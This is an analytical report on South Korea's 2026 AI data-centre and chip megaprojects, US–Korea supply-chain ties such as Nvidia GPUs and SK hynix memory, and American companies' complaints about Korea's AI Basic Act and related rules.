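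In June, officials dismissed doubts about whether the southwest had enough power and water. They argued that its strength in renewable energy would help chipmakers, whose customers increasingly want them to use clean electricity. This argument has some merit, because a factory near a solar or wind farm needs less long-distance transmission. The government had planned a line up the west coast to carry power from the southwest to the capital. The government may now change the later stages, because new projects in the southwest will use 6.3 GW locally, according to 김 (2026), in *‘메가 프로젝트’에 전력수요 지각변동*. The first stage will go ahead as planned.

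But chip fabs have to run through the night, when solar panels produce nothing, so the southwest will still need storage, backup plants or power from elsewhere in place before the fabs open. Water supply is also a concern. Choi warned that climate change was making droughts and floods worse, and thought that infrastructure could decide whether the whole program succeeded. The ministry's promise of 650,000 tons of water would address that concern if it can supply that much in a dry year.

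### Will there be enough demand?

The case for more memory is currently strong. Samsung and SK hynix together make about two-thirds of the world's memory chips, and both have reported record profits. Choi argued that supply could not keep up with demand, and that high prices could eventually hurt the AI industry and, in turn, the chipmakers. Lee Jae-yong said the market believed even heavy investment would not meet demand.

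The danger is that companies order fabs when prices are high and finish them years later, when the boom may be over. SK hynix has protected itself by spending its 400 trillion won in the southwest in stages, subject to market demand and board approval. This is sensible for its shareholders but leaves the state exposed, because power lines and water pipes have to come first, and the government could build them for a cluster that stops at one or two fabs.

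The data centers are a riskier investment because most of them still need customers, while Korean memory makers already sell worldwide. In *데이터센터 18.4GW 짓는다는 정부… “수요 절반은 뻥튀기*, 김 (2026) reports that experts doubt companies have confirmed demand for most of the 18.4 GW. The headline quotes the claim that half of the demand is inflated. 손 makes a similar objection and expects the expansion to cause more local disputes over data center sites.

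The government points to the world market, citing a forecast that countries will invest $5.5 trillion in AI data centers by 2030. Korea's first phase would be about 7.5 percent of that. Choi added that a country cannot depend entirely on foreign AI for its defense and needs computing capacity at home to control its own data. Choi's argument justifies some capacity regardless of the market, but probably not 18.4 GW, and a global forecast doesn't show that customers will choose Donghae or Ulsan. Naver does plan to seek customers abroad for its computing services, particularly in Southeast Asia, according to Han's *Future Survival at Stake… GS Holdings Joins Naver in All-Out Effort* (2026).

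The parts of the program also depend on each other. SK makes memory for AI processors and plans to fill its own data centers with those processors. If the AI boom ended, SK would lose income from chips just as it needed money for the data centers.

### Why the southwest?

The southwest has few large industrial centers and has long been a political base for President Lee's Democratic Party, so it is easy to suspect that politics decided where the fabs would go. Officials reply that the program is meant to spread growth beyond greater Seoul, and that the chip complexes in Gyeonggi may fill up sooner than expected. Lee Jae-yong said Samsung had chosen Gwangju as a candidate because it expected power, water, workers and incentives there. But the government decides most of those incentives, so his account isn't independent evidence. The data centers are better evidence against simple favoritism,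 because SK's site in Ulsan and GS's in Donghae are on the other side of the country.

The location makes the work harder. Workers are reluctant to leave the Seoul area, and supply chains would be more dispersed, according to Park (2026), in *‘Race against time’*. Experts have proposed an airfield in Gwangju as one possible site, but it is still a military base, so the air force would have to move first. Choi thought companies could find enough staff if the government provided housing, schools, hospitals and cultural facilities as good as those around the capital, which would itself be a large program.

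Park Han-woo, a professor at Yeungnam University, was more worried about who would benefit. Park warned of a "predatory cluster", in which large companies from the capital use the region's resources and take the profits back to Seoul. Park wanted local universities, governments and firms to share data and experience, and wanted profits to be reinvested in local companies. The June plan includes local suppliers and training, but it has no obvious way to keep profits in the region.

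### Too many factories and data centers?

On 2 November the National Economic Advisory Council, which advises the president, held a public forum in Seoul on how to turn the megaprojects into a platform for growth. Industry Minister Kim Jung-kwan said the program would end Korea's run of low growth. In his keynote, he referred to 1,600 trillion won, roughly the official total. The experts said the program leaned too heavily toward fabs and data centers and should do more for system semiconductors (chips that process information rather than store it), manufacturing data and the actual use of AI, according to 최 (2026), in *김정관 산업부 장관 “3대 메가프로젝트로 저성장 끊어내고 AI 강국으로 도약*.

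The plan does address these concerns through the ten data factories, the robots for particular industries and the fund for device and defense chips. But that fund comes to about 2 trillion won a year and also has to pay for new kinds of memory, while the southwestern fabs alone will cost 800 trillion won. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the government, because fabs are expensive by nature and good software or data can be worth a lot without costing nearly as much. The critics still have a point about where officials direct their attention, since fabs and gigawatts are easy to count and it is much harder to see whether AI has made a parts maker in Daegu more productive.

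Two of the gaps they described, system semiconductors and manufacturing data, are close to the business of Qualcomm and PTC.

### What had started by December 2026

On 28 November, three days after the roundtable, GS broke ground in Donghae, on the east coast, for the first half of its 2.4 GW campus. It was the first gigawatt-scale data center in the program to reach that stage, according to *AI 데이터센터 메가프로젝트 시동… GS, 1.2GW 동해센터 첫삽* (박, 2026). Ha attended the ceremony with the president.

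GS's building and power permits so far cover only a 100-megawatt (MW) block, due in the first half of 2028, according to Voltgrid News' *GS Breaks Ground on 1.2 GW Donghae AI Data Center* (2026). That is 4 percent of the campus and just over 1 percent of the national first phase. GS has not publicly named a power source for the site, a GPU supplier, a financing partner or a tenant. It also has not said whether its gigawatt figures refer to power drawn from the grid or power available to the computers, which can differ considerably because cooling also uses electricity.

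Local officials have moved fast. According to 장 (2026), in *李대통령 "AI 경쟁, 총성 없는 전쟁*, Gangwon province and the city of Donghae signed an agreement with GS in July and finished the main permits within three months, which Lee praised at the ceremony. On 20 November the science ministry published draft rules that would exempt data centers of up to 50 MW outside the capital region from an assessment of their effect on the grid. The exemption would not have covered GS's first block, which is twice that size.

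However, GS's schedule has slipped by a year. In July, GS expected the first 1.2 GW in 2028 and the rest in 2029, according to w.media's *Gangwon and GS sign agreement for 2.4 GW AI data center campus* (2026), but the dates are now 2029 and 2030. Naver plans 55 MW in the first half of 2027 and 200 MW by 2028 at its existing data center in Sejong, and describes a full gigawatt only as a long-term goal. Even if SK built all of its 5 GW on time, the three projects would total about 6.4 GW in 2029, unless Naver expanded much faster that year. The government's target of 8.4 GW by 2029 therefore looks unachievable.

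SK began its data center in Ulsan with AWS in August 2025, according to The Korea Times' *SK, AWS break ground for AI data center in Ulsan* (2025). That was ten months before the program existed. Lee visited the construction site on 21 November. The national AI computing center is also under way, though it isn't part of the three companies' 8.4 GW. A consortium led by Samsung SDS broke ground on 3 August in Haenam, in the far southwest, according to Han's *South Korea Joins the Global GPU War* (2026). The plan is to install 15,000 AI chips there by 2028, at a cost of 2.5 trillion won.

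The government has changed some construction rules so that companies can order the electrical and telecommunications work for a fab together, according to *이형일 "3대 메가 프로젝트로 미래투자"⋯기업 투자 걸림돌 해소* (황, 2026). Finance Minister Lee Hyoung-il described the change on 7 October to the heads of six business associations, including Chey Tae-won of the Korea Chamber of Commerce and Industry. The association leaders asked for permits and infrastructure to be ready in time for their investments.

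At Donghae, President Lee said the data center would help attract early investment from global companies. A foreign tenant would be good evidence of demand, and GS could show the contract to its lenders.

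## What could American companies add in data centers, chips and factories?

김 quotes James Kim as telling the roundtable that Korea and the United States have complementary strengths in AI technology, semiconductors and advanced manufacturing, but James Kim did not explain which country would supply what. The claim fits AI processors and memory best, because each country sells the other something that is hard to get elsewhere. It fits cloud computing less well, since AWS and Naver sell much the same service in Korea, and it hardly fits phones, where Apple and Samsung are rivals.

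### How the supply chain works

Most AI data centers run on GPUs that Nvidia designed in California. Nvidia has no chip factories, so it pays contract manufacturers, mainly TSMC in Taiwan, to make the processors. SK hynix and Samsung make the GPUs' high-bandwidth memory in Korea by stacking memory chips and connecting them with thousands of tiny vertical wires. During packaging, a manufacturer places several of these stacks right beside the processor. The short distance and the many wires matter because a GPU can calculate faster than ordinary memory can deliver numbers, which leaves it idle part of the time.

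Server makers build the finished processors into racks. A cloud company such as AWS then installs the racks in a data center, links them with optical fiber and rents out the computing time. A carmaker or shipyard can rent that time to train a model on its own production records, then run the model on a smaller chip inside a robot or vehicle. Korea is also strong at this stage, because its factories produce the records used to train industrial AI.

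An AI partnership between Korea and the United States would still depend on Taiwan's TSMC. Samsung also makes processors under contract, but TSMC makes most of the advanced ones. If TSMC's factories stopped, the two countries could not quickly replace the lost GPUs.

### Who depends on whom?

On 24 July 2026, SK Group and Nvidia signed letters of intent for a partnership worth more than $500 billion (NVIDIA, 2026). SK Telecom would build up to 2 GW of data centers in Korea using Vera Rubin, Nvidia's new computing system, and open the first in 2027. SK hynix would supply HBM4, the latest generation of high-bandwidth memory, for the same system.

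SK Telecom would buy processors from Nvidia, and Nvidia would buy memory from SK hynix. Two gigawatts would cost about $100 billion at the price of the megaprojects' other data centers, so memory presumably accounts for most of the $500 billion. That would make the deal largely a forecast of Korean exports. It is not a $500 billion American investment in Korea, nor is it a firm order. SK hynix added a notice that nobody should rely on the press release for any contract, commitment or investment decision.

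Nvidia and SK hynix's work on memory is based on a multiyear agreement from June. Nvidia says the agreement is meant to secure supply even though advanced memory takes a long time to develop. According to Digital Today, the companies will jointly develop memory for the Vera Rubin system, the Vera processor, a personal computer and Jetson Thor, a computer for robots. Joint development commits the companies to each other, because SK hynix has to design its memory for processors that don't exist yet, and Nvidia can't easily change suppliers halfway through.

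Huang told an audience in San Francisco in July that Nvidia could not have built its AI supercomputers without Korea's invention of high-bandwidth memory. Sam Altman of OpenAI said there would have been no AI revolution without Korea, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic praised the country's chips, infrastructure and talent. They were complimenting a visiting president, and the remarks come from Nvidia's own account of the event, but Huang is basically right about memory.

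Nvidia's main alternative to SK hynix and Samsung is Micron, a direct American competitor. Micron is too small to replace both, but Nvidia can use it to bargain over prices, and Washington has subsidized its US factories. Memory is therefore both the best example of the two countries' complementary strengths and an industry in which they compete.

Korea's dependence on Nvidia became visible in November, when Samsung shares rose 8.85 percent and SK hynix shares 11.71 percent on the morning after Jensen Huang returned as Nvidia's chief executive. The Korean exchange paused automated trading within six minutes of opening. Lee (2026), in *Jensen Huang saga exposes Korea's Nvidia dependence*, takes the rally as proof of Nvidia's power over Korean companies, since Hyundai Motor and Naver rose too.

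But Micron had gained 19 percent in New York the day before, more than either Korean company. Investors seem to have been revaluing the whole AI industry, and Korea has a lot of it. One industry official reminded Lee that Nvidia is only one of the major customers of the two memory makers. SK was also working on a long-term memory deal with Microsoft, according to *SK그룹, 엔비디아와 5000억 달러 규모 AI 협력…글로벌 빅테크 동맹 확대* (임, 2026). A general fall in AI spending would hurt the memory makers more than trouble at Nvidia alone.

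Korea's data centers face a different risk from its memory makers. A data center designed around Nvidia's systems can't do much until the GPUs arrive, whereas a memory maker can sell to other customers if one buys less, at least while memory is scarce.

### What happened to the 260,000 GPUs?

During Huang's visit to Korea in October 2025, Nvidia promised to sell 260,000 GPUs there. Samsung, SK, Hyundai Motor Group and the government would each get 50,000, and Naver's cloud subsidiary would get 60,000.

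The government plans to buy 35,000 of its share directly and get the other 15,000 through the national AI computing center. By 13 November 2026 it had secured about 21,000 of the 35,000 and expected the remaining 14,000 by early 2027, according to 안 (2026), *배경훈 부총리 "젠슨 황 사임에도 GPU 공급·협력 계속*. The ministry gives these figures as Nvidia B200 equivalents, based on computing power, so the actual number of chips may differ.

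After a year, the government had 60 percent of its direct purchases and 42 percent of its whole share. That is reasonable progress, but it is only 8 percent of the 260,000 GPUs pledged. Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon said the overall plan was on schedule but gave no delivery figures for the 210,000 GPUs that the four companies are buying. Those GPUs make up most of the pledge, so it is hard to judge how much of it Nvidia has kept.

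Newer plans also exceed the pledge. Nvidia, Naver and the investment firm Brookfield intend to expand Naver's data center in Sejong to 200 MW, enough for roughly 100,000 GPUs. At that ratio, SK Telecom's planned 2 GW of capacity would support about a million GPUs, nearly four times the number promised to the whole country in 2025.

### The emergency meetings

Members of the Assembly were already asking about the GPUs before Huang resigned. 이 (2026) reported in *정부, 젠슨황 논란에 "한국 GPU 확보 차질 없을 것* that on 9 November the science ministry told Park Jeong-ha of the opposition People Power Party that it expected the GPUs to arrive as contracted. Huang resigned on 12 November, and the government held two emergency meetings the next day.

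Ryu Je-myung, the second vice minister of science, led the first one in the morning. Nvidia's Korean office assured the ministry that the supply plan was a company commitment and did not depend on Huang. The ministry found no disruption and decided against a special task force, according to *젠슨 황 사퇴에 韓 정부도 긴급 대응⋯GPU·AI 협력 영향 점검* (안 and 최, 2026).

Ha and eight others from the presidential council met with officials from the science and industry ministries. They reviewed delivery dates, Nvidia's technical support and its future investment, and considered what the change could mean for the three megaprojects. Ha wanted to use the uncertainty as an opportunity to link new AI infrastructure to Korea's plans for physical AI.

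Shin Jin-woo, who chairs the council's subcommittee on technology and infrastructure, said Korea should keep working with Nvidia but get more out of the GPUs it already has and widen its choice of processors to include Korean ones (김 (2026), in *국가AI전략위, '젠슨 황 사퇴' 긴급회의…GPU 공급 점검*). For example, keeping a cluster busy three-quarters of the time instead of half would add as much computing as buying 50% more GPUs.

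The main doubt about Nvidia's assurance came from Elon Musk, whose companies buy Nvidia's chips. He wrote that many of Nvidia's supply deals were handshake agreements with Huang and that the company would lose some of them. Huang had said in interviews that Nvidia had no formal contract with TSMC, despite hundreds of billions of dollars in business over 30 years. *Gov't says Nvidia's Korea pledges remain intact despite Jensen Huang's exit* (Nam, 2026) reported that a Korean industry official thought verbal promises might need another look.

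Korea was worried about Nvidia's sales, but Musk was mainly describing how the company gets its supplies. Nvidia has an interest in selling GPUs to customers who can pay, whoever runs it. The government also buys its GPUs through cloud companies under contract. The larger private orders are harder to assess, but a change of chief executive would more likely have affected their timing and priority than ended them.

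Nvidia reinstated Huang on 23 November, days after its board had ruled out his return, as The Korea Times' *Nvidia reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* (2026) reported. The immediate worry had passed by the time Ha met the American companies, none of which could have replaced Nvidia's GPUs at that scale.

### AWS and the Ulsan data center

AWS has the largest Korean data center business of the seven companies. It opened its first group of data centers in Seoul in 2016 and reported spending 2.73 trillion won ($2.1 billion) in Korea from 2018 to 2022. In 2023 it promised another 7.85 trillion won ($5.9 billion) by 2027. In October 2025 its chief executive, Matt Garman, announced at least $5 billion more by 2031. The periods of these pledges overlap, so adding them together could count some projects twice.

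The most concrete project is the AI data center that SK Telecom and AWS are building in Ulsan, an industrial city on the southeast coast. It started as a 100 MW project costing about 7 trillion won ($5.2 billion) and should open in the second half of 2027. In July SK Telecom said it would expand the site to 1 GW.

SK's chairman, Chey Tae-won, told reporters in September that Ulsan had "almost come all the way to 900 megawatts" (Lee, 2026, *SK chairman says Ulsan AI data center expansion nearing 900 megawatts*). News reports interpreted the figure differently. *최태원 SK 회장, “울산 AI 데이터센터 협의, 900㎿까지 진척* (전, 2026) took it to describe the progress of talks, *SK chairman calls for sustainable AI biz model amid investment boom* (The Korea Times, 2026) treated it as capacity under construction, and *SK集团会长崔泰源：蔚山AI数据中心容量已扩大至近900兆瓦* (第一财经, 2026) described it as installed capacity.

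전 is almost certainly right. Chey mentioned continuing discussions with big technology companies and said an announcement would come soon. The cost also supports this, because seven trillion won for 100 MW is 70 trillion won per gigawatt, close to the average for the megaprojects. If the same money had to cover 900 MW, the price would be less than 8 trillion won per gigawatt, which would hardly pay for the buildings. A further 800 MW would probably cost more than 50 trillion won, and SK hasn't named the companies that would pay for it or use it.

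Anthropic is one possible user, since 임 lists a data center with Anthropic and AWS among SK's July agreements. SK Telecom expects to switch on its first 5 GW in stages from 2029, according to its press release in Thailand Business News' *SK Telecom Pursues 15GW AI Data Center Buildout*, while the government's plan has all 5 GW ready by that year.

On his November visit to Ulsan, President Lee said he expected the project to encourage other global AI companies to invest, and he promised help with a shortage of construction workers for advanced facilities (The Korea Times' *Lee visits AI data center construction site in Ulsan* (2026)). AWS can bring customers and experience, but it can't do much about a shortage of Korean electricians. The fabs will need many of the same workers.

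SK is also becoming a competitor of AWS. Under a 2025 plan, it is building a cluster of more than 50,000 Nvidia GPUs, with the first phase due in late 2027. SK will use the cluster for its own companies and rent computing power to outsiders, according to Nvidia. Korean manufacturers could soon choose between AWS in Ulsan and SK's service, and that competition should help keep prices down.

### How much money has changed hands?

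The clearest payment was Nvidia's purchase of newly issued Naver shares for 1.34 trillion won on 6 November 2026, which gave Nvidia a 4.13 percent stake. The investment is part of the two companies' joint data center business, and Naver will presumably spend some of the money on Nvidia's GPUs.

| Project | Amount | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's stake in Naver | 1.34 trillion won ($1.0 billion) | Paid |
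| Government's direct GPU purchases | 35,000 GPUs (B200 equivalent) | About 21,000 secured by mid-November |
| SK and AWS in Ulsan, first 100 MW | 7 trillion won ($5.2 billion) | Under construction |
| Ulsan expansion to 1 GW | No agreed cost published | In talks as of September |
| AWS's further investment by 2031 | At least $5 billion | Announced |
| Brookfield's investment with Naver | No amount given | Planned |
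| SK and Nvidia partnership | More than $500 billion | Letters of intent |

The largest figures are the least certain. NVIDIA says Brookfield manages about $100 billion of AI infrastructure assets, but that is a worldwide total, and Brookfield's investment with Naver is still a plan. The 7 trillion won for Ulsan is the project's expected cost, and the partners have presumably spent only part of it so far.

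OpenAI's plans in Korea are at the announcement stage. In October 2025 it signed letters of intent with Samsung and SK, which would expand memory production for its Stargate data centers and explore building data centers in Korea. The target was 900,000 memory wafers a month, a very large amount for one customer. In July 2026 Samsung's chairman, Lee Jae-yong, was still discussing cooperation on AI and chips with OpenAI's founder, according to a headline in 第一财经.

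### Qualcomm, Apple and Corning

Qualcomm designs processors for devices that have to run AI on little power. Samsung uses them in many Galaxy phones but also designs a competing processor, Exynos. Samsung made Qualcomm's best phone chips until Qualcomm moved that work to TSMC in 2022. Winning it back would help Samsung's contract chipmaking business, which is much weaker than its memory business, and Korea needs those orders more than it needs Qualcomm's processors.

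Cars and robots are a more promising market for cooperation. A factory robot needs a processor on board because relying on a distant data center would delay its movements. Hyundai Motor Group chose Qualcomm's chips in 2023 for the screens and entertainment systems of its purpose-built vans. It is also working with Nvidia, which will provide a driving computer for Hyundai's vehicles and has helped the company design a standard platform for robots. Korean companies can use the competition between the two American suppliers to negotiate better terms.

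Qualcomm announced data center processors for inference in October 2025. Korean NPU makers compete for the same customers, so the policy of widening the choice of processors could help Qualcomm if officials want more suppliers from any country, or hurt it if they want more Korean ones.

Apple is more important to Korea as a customer than as an investor. It buys screens from Samsung Display and LG Display, camera modules from LG Innotek and memory from both Korean memory makers. It doesn't appear to have announced an AI investment in Korea comparable to AWS's. It did open a center in Pohang in 2022 that helps small Korean manufacturers try out modern production equipment, under a 100 billion won ($75 million) settlement with Korea's competition regulator over its treatment of mobile carriers.

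Corning makes screen glass in Asan, south of Seoul, and said in 2023 that it would invest $1.5 billion in Korea over five years, largely to produce bendable glass. It also makes optical fiber, which AI data centers need in large quantities because thousands of GPUs have to exchange data while training a single model. LS Cable & System and other Korean companies make optical cable too, so Corning would have to compete for the megaprojects' orders.

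Corning's best opportunity may be in packaging. It sells glass plates that support very thin chips while manufacturers stack and connect them. Samsung plans to expand its packaging of high-bandwidth memory at Onyang, in the same city as Corning's glass plant.

### A steel mill that uses AI

The case for cooperation sounds most natural in factories, but it also has the least evidence there. Nvidia quotes Chey as saying that SK and Nvidia are applying AI to the design and manufacture of semiconductors, but reports no measured improvement. The steelmaker POSCO provides an older example with numbers.

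POSCO coats steel sheet for car bodies with zinc to stop it from rusting. The sheet runs through a bath of molten zinc and then between two jets of air, which blow off the excess. The weight of the remaining zinc depends on the sheet's speed, the air pressure and the distance to the jets. Operators used to set these by hand. The gauge that weighs the coating is well down the line, so a long stretch of steel would go past before anyone noticed a mistake.

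In 2017 POSCO introduced an AI system at its Gwangyang works that predicts the coating weight from conditions on the line and adjusts the jets automatically. POSCO says the largest deviation from the target fell from 7 grams per square meter to 0.5 grams.

Suppose a carmaker requires at least 100 grams of zinc per square meter. An operator who may be off by 7 grams has to aim for 107, while the AI system can aim for 100.5. That saves 6.5 grams, or about 6 percent of the zinc, on every square meter. The real saving is probably smaller, because a good operator was rarely off by the full 7 grams, but even half that amount would be worthwhile on a line that runs day and night.

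POSCO developed the system with a Korean university, so it didn't need an American partner for its main ideas. The project required years of reliable records, engineers who understood both zinc and statistics, and a process that repeats all day. A parts maker with 50 employees may have none of these. American software and rented computing power could be more useful to such a company than to POSCO, which can afford its own.

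### PTC and the data in Korean factories

PTC's main products are Creo, which engineers use to design parts, and Windchill, which tracks every version of a product and its components. Suppose a factory finds a cracked bracket. With good records, an engineer can trace it to a drawing, a supplier and a batch, and an AI model can look for the same pattern in thousands of other cases. If the drawing is in one system, the supplier's name is in a spreadsheet and the inspection result is on paper, the model has little usable data. PTC's Alex Kim made the same argument at AMCHAM's July forum. It is a good argument, though PTC has a commercial interest in making it because it sells Windchill.

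PTC has strong European competitors in Siemens and Dassault Systèmes, so Korea doesn't depend on the United States for this kind of software. Switching is still hard for a manufacturer with 20 years of designs in one system. At a forum in June, Kim said customers were asking how Korean companies could use AI to make an impact worldwide (Park (2026), in *Ambassadors, business leaders gather to chart Korea's path as global AI leader*). One practical answer is for suppliers to share a design system with their foreign customers, which makes it easier to work together.

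Much of the know-how in Korean factories isn't in any software yet. In *Korea's blueprint* (Nam, 2026), Lim Jong-in suggests recording how experienced shipbuilders weld and turning the recordings into training data for humanoid robots. In the same discussion, Lee Do-kyung proposed making Korea a base where the United States and its allies could produce and repair AI-powered equipment. Lee gave the example of a part for a broken drone motor, which could take three to four months to arrive by sea from the American mainland.

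Both ideas use the working shipyards and factories, with skilled workers, that Korea has and American AI companies lack. But if a shipyard sells its welding data to an American robot maker for a one-time fee, it may later have to rent back its own workers' skills, and its foreign competitors could rent them too. A shipyard that keeps ownership of the data and licenses it for particular uses is in a stronger position. The welders should probably benefit too.

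### Would foreign clouds speed Korea up or leave it dependent?

The case that American companies would add speed is fairly strong. SK and AWS already have an opening date for Ulsan, while GS's much larger campus in Donghae has no publicly named tenant. A global cloud company brings customers, knows how to run large clusters, and shares the risk that demand never comes. Chey raised that risk in Ulsan, warning that a bubble could form if AI investments don't earn enough.

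Foreign clouds also help companies that will never build a data center. A startup in Daegu can rent a few GPUs for an afternoon instead of waiting for a government program. If it sells abroad, it can run the same software in AWS's data centers in other countries, which a purely Korean cloud can't offer on the same scale.

The case against begins with the difficulty of leaving a cloud provider. Each provider has its own databases and tools, and software written for them is expensive to move, so the provider can raise prices or change its terms. Korea has been in a similar position with Qualcomm, whose patents phone makers can't avoid. The Korea Fair Trade Commission fined Qualcomm 1.03 trillion won in 2016 for abusing that power. The Supreme Court upheld the fine in 2023, after more than six years, which is a very long time in AI.

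Relying on American companies also carries a political risk, because they have to follow American law and a future administration could restrict what they sell or to whom. This risk is the main concern behind sovereign AI. It is a good reason to keep some capacity under Korean control for hospital records and military planning, but a much weaker reason to keep a business such as a cosmetics company off AWS.

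However, choosing Naver over AWS would remove only part of Korea's dependence on American technology. Naver's new cluster will run on Nvidia's processors, and Nvidia now owns a small stake in Naver. A Korean cloud gives Korea more control over its data, its staff and the terms of service, but the chips are still American designs made largely in Taiwan. That would change only if Korean NPUs became good enough for customers to choose them.

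Nvidia has agreed to connect Korean AI chips to its platform through NVLink, its high-speed link between processors. This would help a Korean chipmaker find its first customers, because they could add its chips to systems they already use. But the chipmaker would depend on a connection that its biggest competitor controls.

Foreign clouds are probably worth using for most Korean companies, as long as the companies can leave them. A manufacturer can protect itself by keeping a complete copy of its data, using common file formats and occasionally testing whether its models still run elsewhere. These precautions cost money and are easy to put off, so the government could require them when it funds a factory's AI project, whether the computing power comes from AWS, SK or Naver.

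## Which Korean rules do American companies want changed?

Lee and the other reporters don't name any law that companies asked Ha to change at the roundtable. But James Kim's call for a "predictable, business-friendly policy environment" closely resembles an answer in AMCHAM's 2026 business survey. The chamber's annual report, published two weeks later, lists the rules its members dislike.

### What AMCHAM means by "predictable"

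In AMCHAM Korea's *AMCHAM Business Survey 2026* (2026), 67 percent of respondents chose "predictable and business-friendly AI regulatory frameworks" as an urgent AI reform. Rules on sending data abroad came second with 41 percent. Only 19 percent chose policy on AI infrastructure and data centers, which most accounts of the roundtable mention first. Few companies would oppose predictable and business-friendly rules, so the top answer is little help in identifying which rules they want changed.

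The sample was probably small too. AMCHAM has about 800 member companies and affiliates, but the percentages would fit a survey of 64 respondents, about 43 of whom would have chosen the top answer. Respondents also had complaints beyond AI. When asked what makes Korea less attractive for a regional headquarters, 71 percent chose labor policy and 18 percent chose digital and data regulation.

The annual report is more specific and covers 75 issues in 11 industries, up from 66 issues the year before (Lee, 2026, *AMCHAM report highlights regulatory hurdles facing U.S. firms in Korea*). On AI, AMCHAM Korea asks the government to use the AI Basic Act's grace period to collect feedback from industry and to interpret "high-impact AI" narrowly. It also wants copyright rules that make it easier to train models, and privacy law enforcement that gives more weight to actual risk. The report lists Ha's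 council among the agencies responsible for AI, but not among those responsible for cloud certification, platforms or network fees, so if the companies raised regulation with Ha, the AI Basic Act was the obvious place to start.

Kim had explained the complaint about predictability a year earlier, in a meeting with the chairman of the Korea Fair Trade Commission (KFTC), the competition regulator. He said privacy and platform rules carried large fines, but their scope could vary with interpretation, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AMCHAM Meets Fair Trade Commission Chief*. A company therefore can't predict what fines a new product might bring.

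However, American groups also object to several strict rules that are easy to predict because they specify a clear number.

### What the AI Basic Act requires

The act applies to companies that develop AI or build it into their own products or services, but not to people who only use those products. A company's duties depend mainly on what its AI does, how much computing went into it, and whether the company has an office in Korea.

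To count as "high-impact AI", a system must have the potential to significantly affect human life, safety or fundamental rights, and must be used in one of the areas the act lists. In CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), these areas include energy, drinking water, health care, medical devices, nuclear facilities, transport, hiring, loans, student assessment, public services and the use of biometric data in criminal investigations. The government can add others by decree.

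A provider has to check beforehand whether its product is high-impact and can ask the science ministry for a ruling. If the product is high-impact, the provider needs plans for managing risks and protecting users, and a person who supervises the system. It must also give a meaningful explanation of the AI's results, the main criteria behind them and the training data, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). Shin & Kim add that the provider must keep its safety records for five years and publish the main points of its plans, leaving out trade secrets.

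Providers of generative AI must tell users in advance that they are dealing with AI and must label the output. The label can be visible or it can be invisible, such as machine-readable data in an image file. If the label is invisible, the provider must also tell the user at least once, in writing or speech, that AI made the content. Output that people could easily mistake for reality needs a notice they will clearly recognize.

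Safety duties apply to an AI system if its training used at least 10²⁶ calculations in total, it uses the most advanced techniques, and it poses a broad and serious risk. The roughly 21,000 GPUs that the Korean government had secured by November would take about two months to do that many calculations, assuming they ran continuously at 40 percent of their theoretical speed. The developer must identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life, monitor safety incidents and report the results to the ministry.

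In September 2025 the ministry held that no model in the world met the standard, according to The Asia Business Daily. The largest models of 2026 have almost certainly passed the computing threshold.

### How the act would apply to a foreign chatbot

Suppose a California company has no office in Korea but offers Koreans a chatbot that writes text and makes pictures. On an average day 300,000 people in Korea use it. The company earned 400 billion won ($302 million) last year, all of it from AI, and used 3 × 10²⁵ calculations to train its model.

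| Duty | What triggers it | Does it apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Advance notice and labels | Offering generative AI | Yes |
| Safety measures for powerful models | At least 10²⁶ calculations in training, plus the criteria on technology and risk | No, the model used less than a third of that amount |
| High-impact duties | A listed use that could seriously affect people | Not for ordinary conversation |
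| Representative in Korea | Total revenue of 1 trillion won ($754 million), AI revenue of 10 billion won ($7.5 million), or a million daily users in Korea | Yes, because of its AI revenue |

The company has to appoint a representative because meeting any one of the three thresholds is enough, even though it falls well short of the other two. Shin & Kim describe the user threshold as covering only users in Korea but mention no such limit for revenue, so a company could need a representative because of its sales outside Korea. The International Trade Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, warns that the rule is particularly relevant to American AI, cloud and software companies that serve Korea from abroad.

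The company's position would change if it sold a version of the chatbot that ranks job applicants, because hiring is on the list. A new model trained with ten times as much computing power would exceed the safety threshold.

The harder case is a Korean bank that uses the ordinary chatbot to assess loans. The bank is now providing a high-impact service, but the act requires both developers and the companies that use their models to manage risk. The California company may not know how the bank is using the chatbot.

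### Fines and the grace period

The highest fine is 30 million won ($22,600) per violation, according to AlgeriaTech's *What the Law Actually Says*. That is less than 0.01 percent of the imaginary company's revenue, so the company could easily spend more on lawyers. The ministry can also issue corrective orders and suspend a dangerous service, which would matter much more to a large provider.

The ministry isn't imposing fines yet. The grace period began when the act took effect on 22 January 2026 and will last at least a year. AMCHAM writes that the ministry has also suspended investigations, while AlgeriaTech stresses that it can still investigate. Both may be right, since the ministry can suspend investigations without losing the power to conduct them. The act already applies, and AMCHAM warns members that customers or other businesses can still sue.

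Companies don't yet have all the instructions they need. The ministry published draft notices on high-impact AI in March and on powerful models in July, but had finalized neither by 29 October. If the grace period ended on the earliest possible date, companies would have less than three months to adapt to rules that weren't yet final.

The National Assembly has already amended the act once, but the amendment did not narrow the duties that American companies dislike. It passed on 30 December 2025, and its last parts took effect on 21 July 2026. Public bodies must now consider AI products first when they buy, and the government must help people who have difficulty using AI. According to Shin & Kim, the ministry's draft decree included job seekers, farmers, fishers and employees of small companies outside the capital region in that group.

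Members of the Assembly introduced nine more amendments between 22 June and 3 August, according to *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026). One would exempt simple editing, such as color correction, from labeling. Another would let the state designate and manage AI models that threaten national security. A third would require companies to set limits in advance on what an AI agent may do. The Assembly could easily relax one part of the act while tightening another.

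### What American companies dislike about the act

The CCIA (2025), an American association of computer and internet companies, objected that the act's term for an AI company was too broad. It wanted one set of duties for developers and another for companies that put AI into services. That would help the chatbot provider with the bank, because each company would be responsible for what it can control.

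BSA, a software industry group, opposed a threshold based only on computing. A developer can make a smaller model dangerous by giving it the right training data, so the amount of computing is a crude measure of risk, though a company can calculate it before training starts. The ministry's additional criteria address part of BSA's objection but make it harder for a company to know whether it is covered.

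*One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, proposed dropping the revenue and user thresholds that determine which foreign companies must appoint a Korean representative. It would apply stricter oversight only to high-impact AI, whether the provider is Korean or foreign. This is a good argument about risk, since a harmless translation app can have a million users. But the representative is there to give Korean officials someone they can reach, and they don't need one for Naver because it has offices in Korea.

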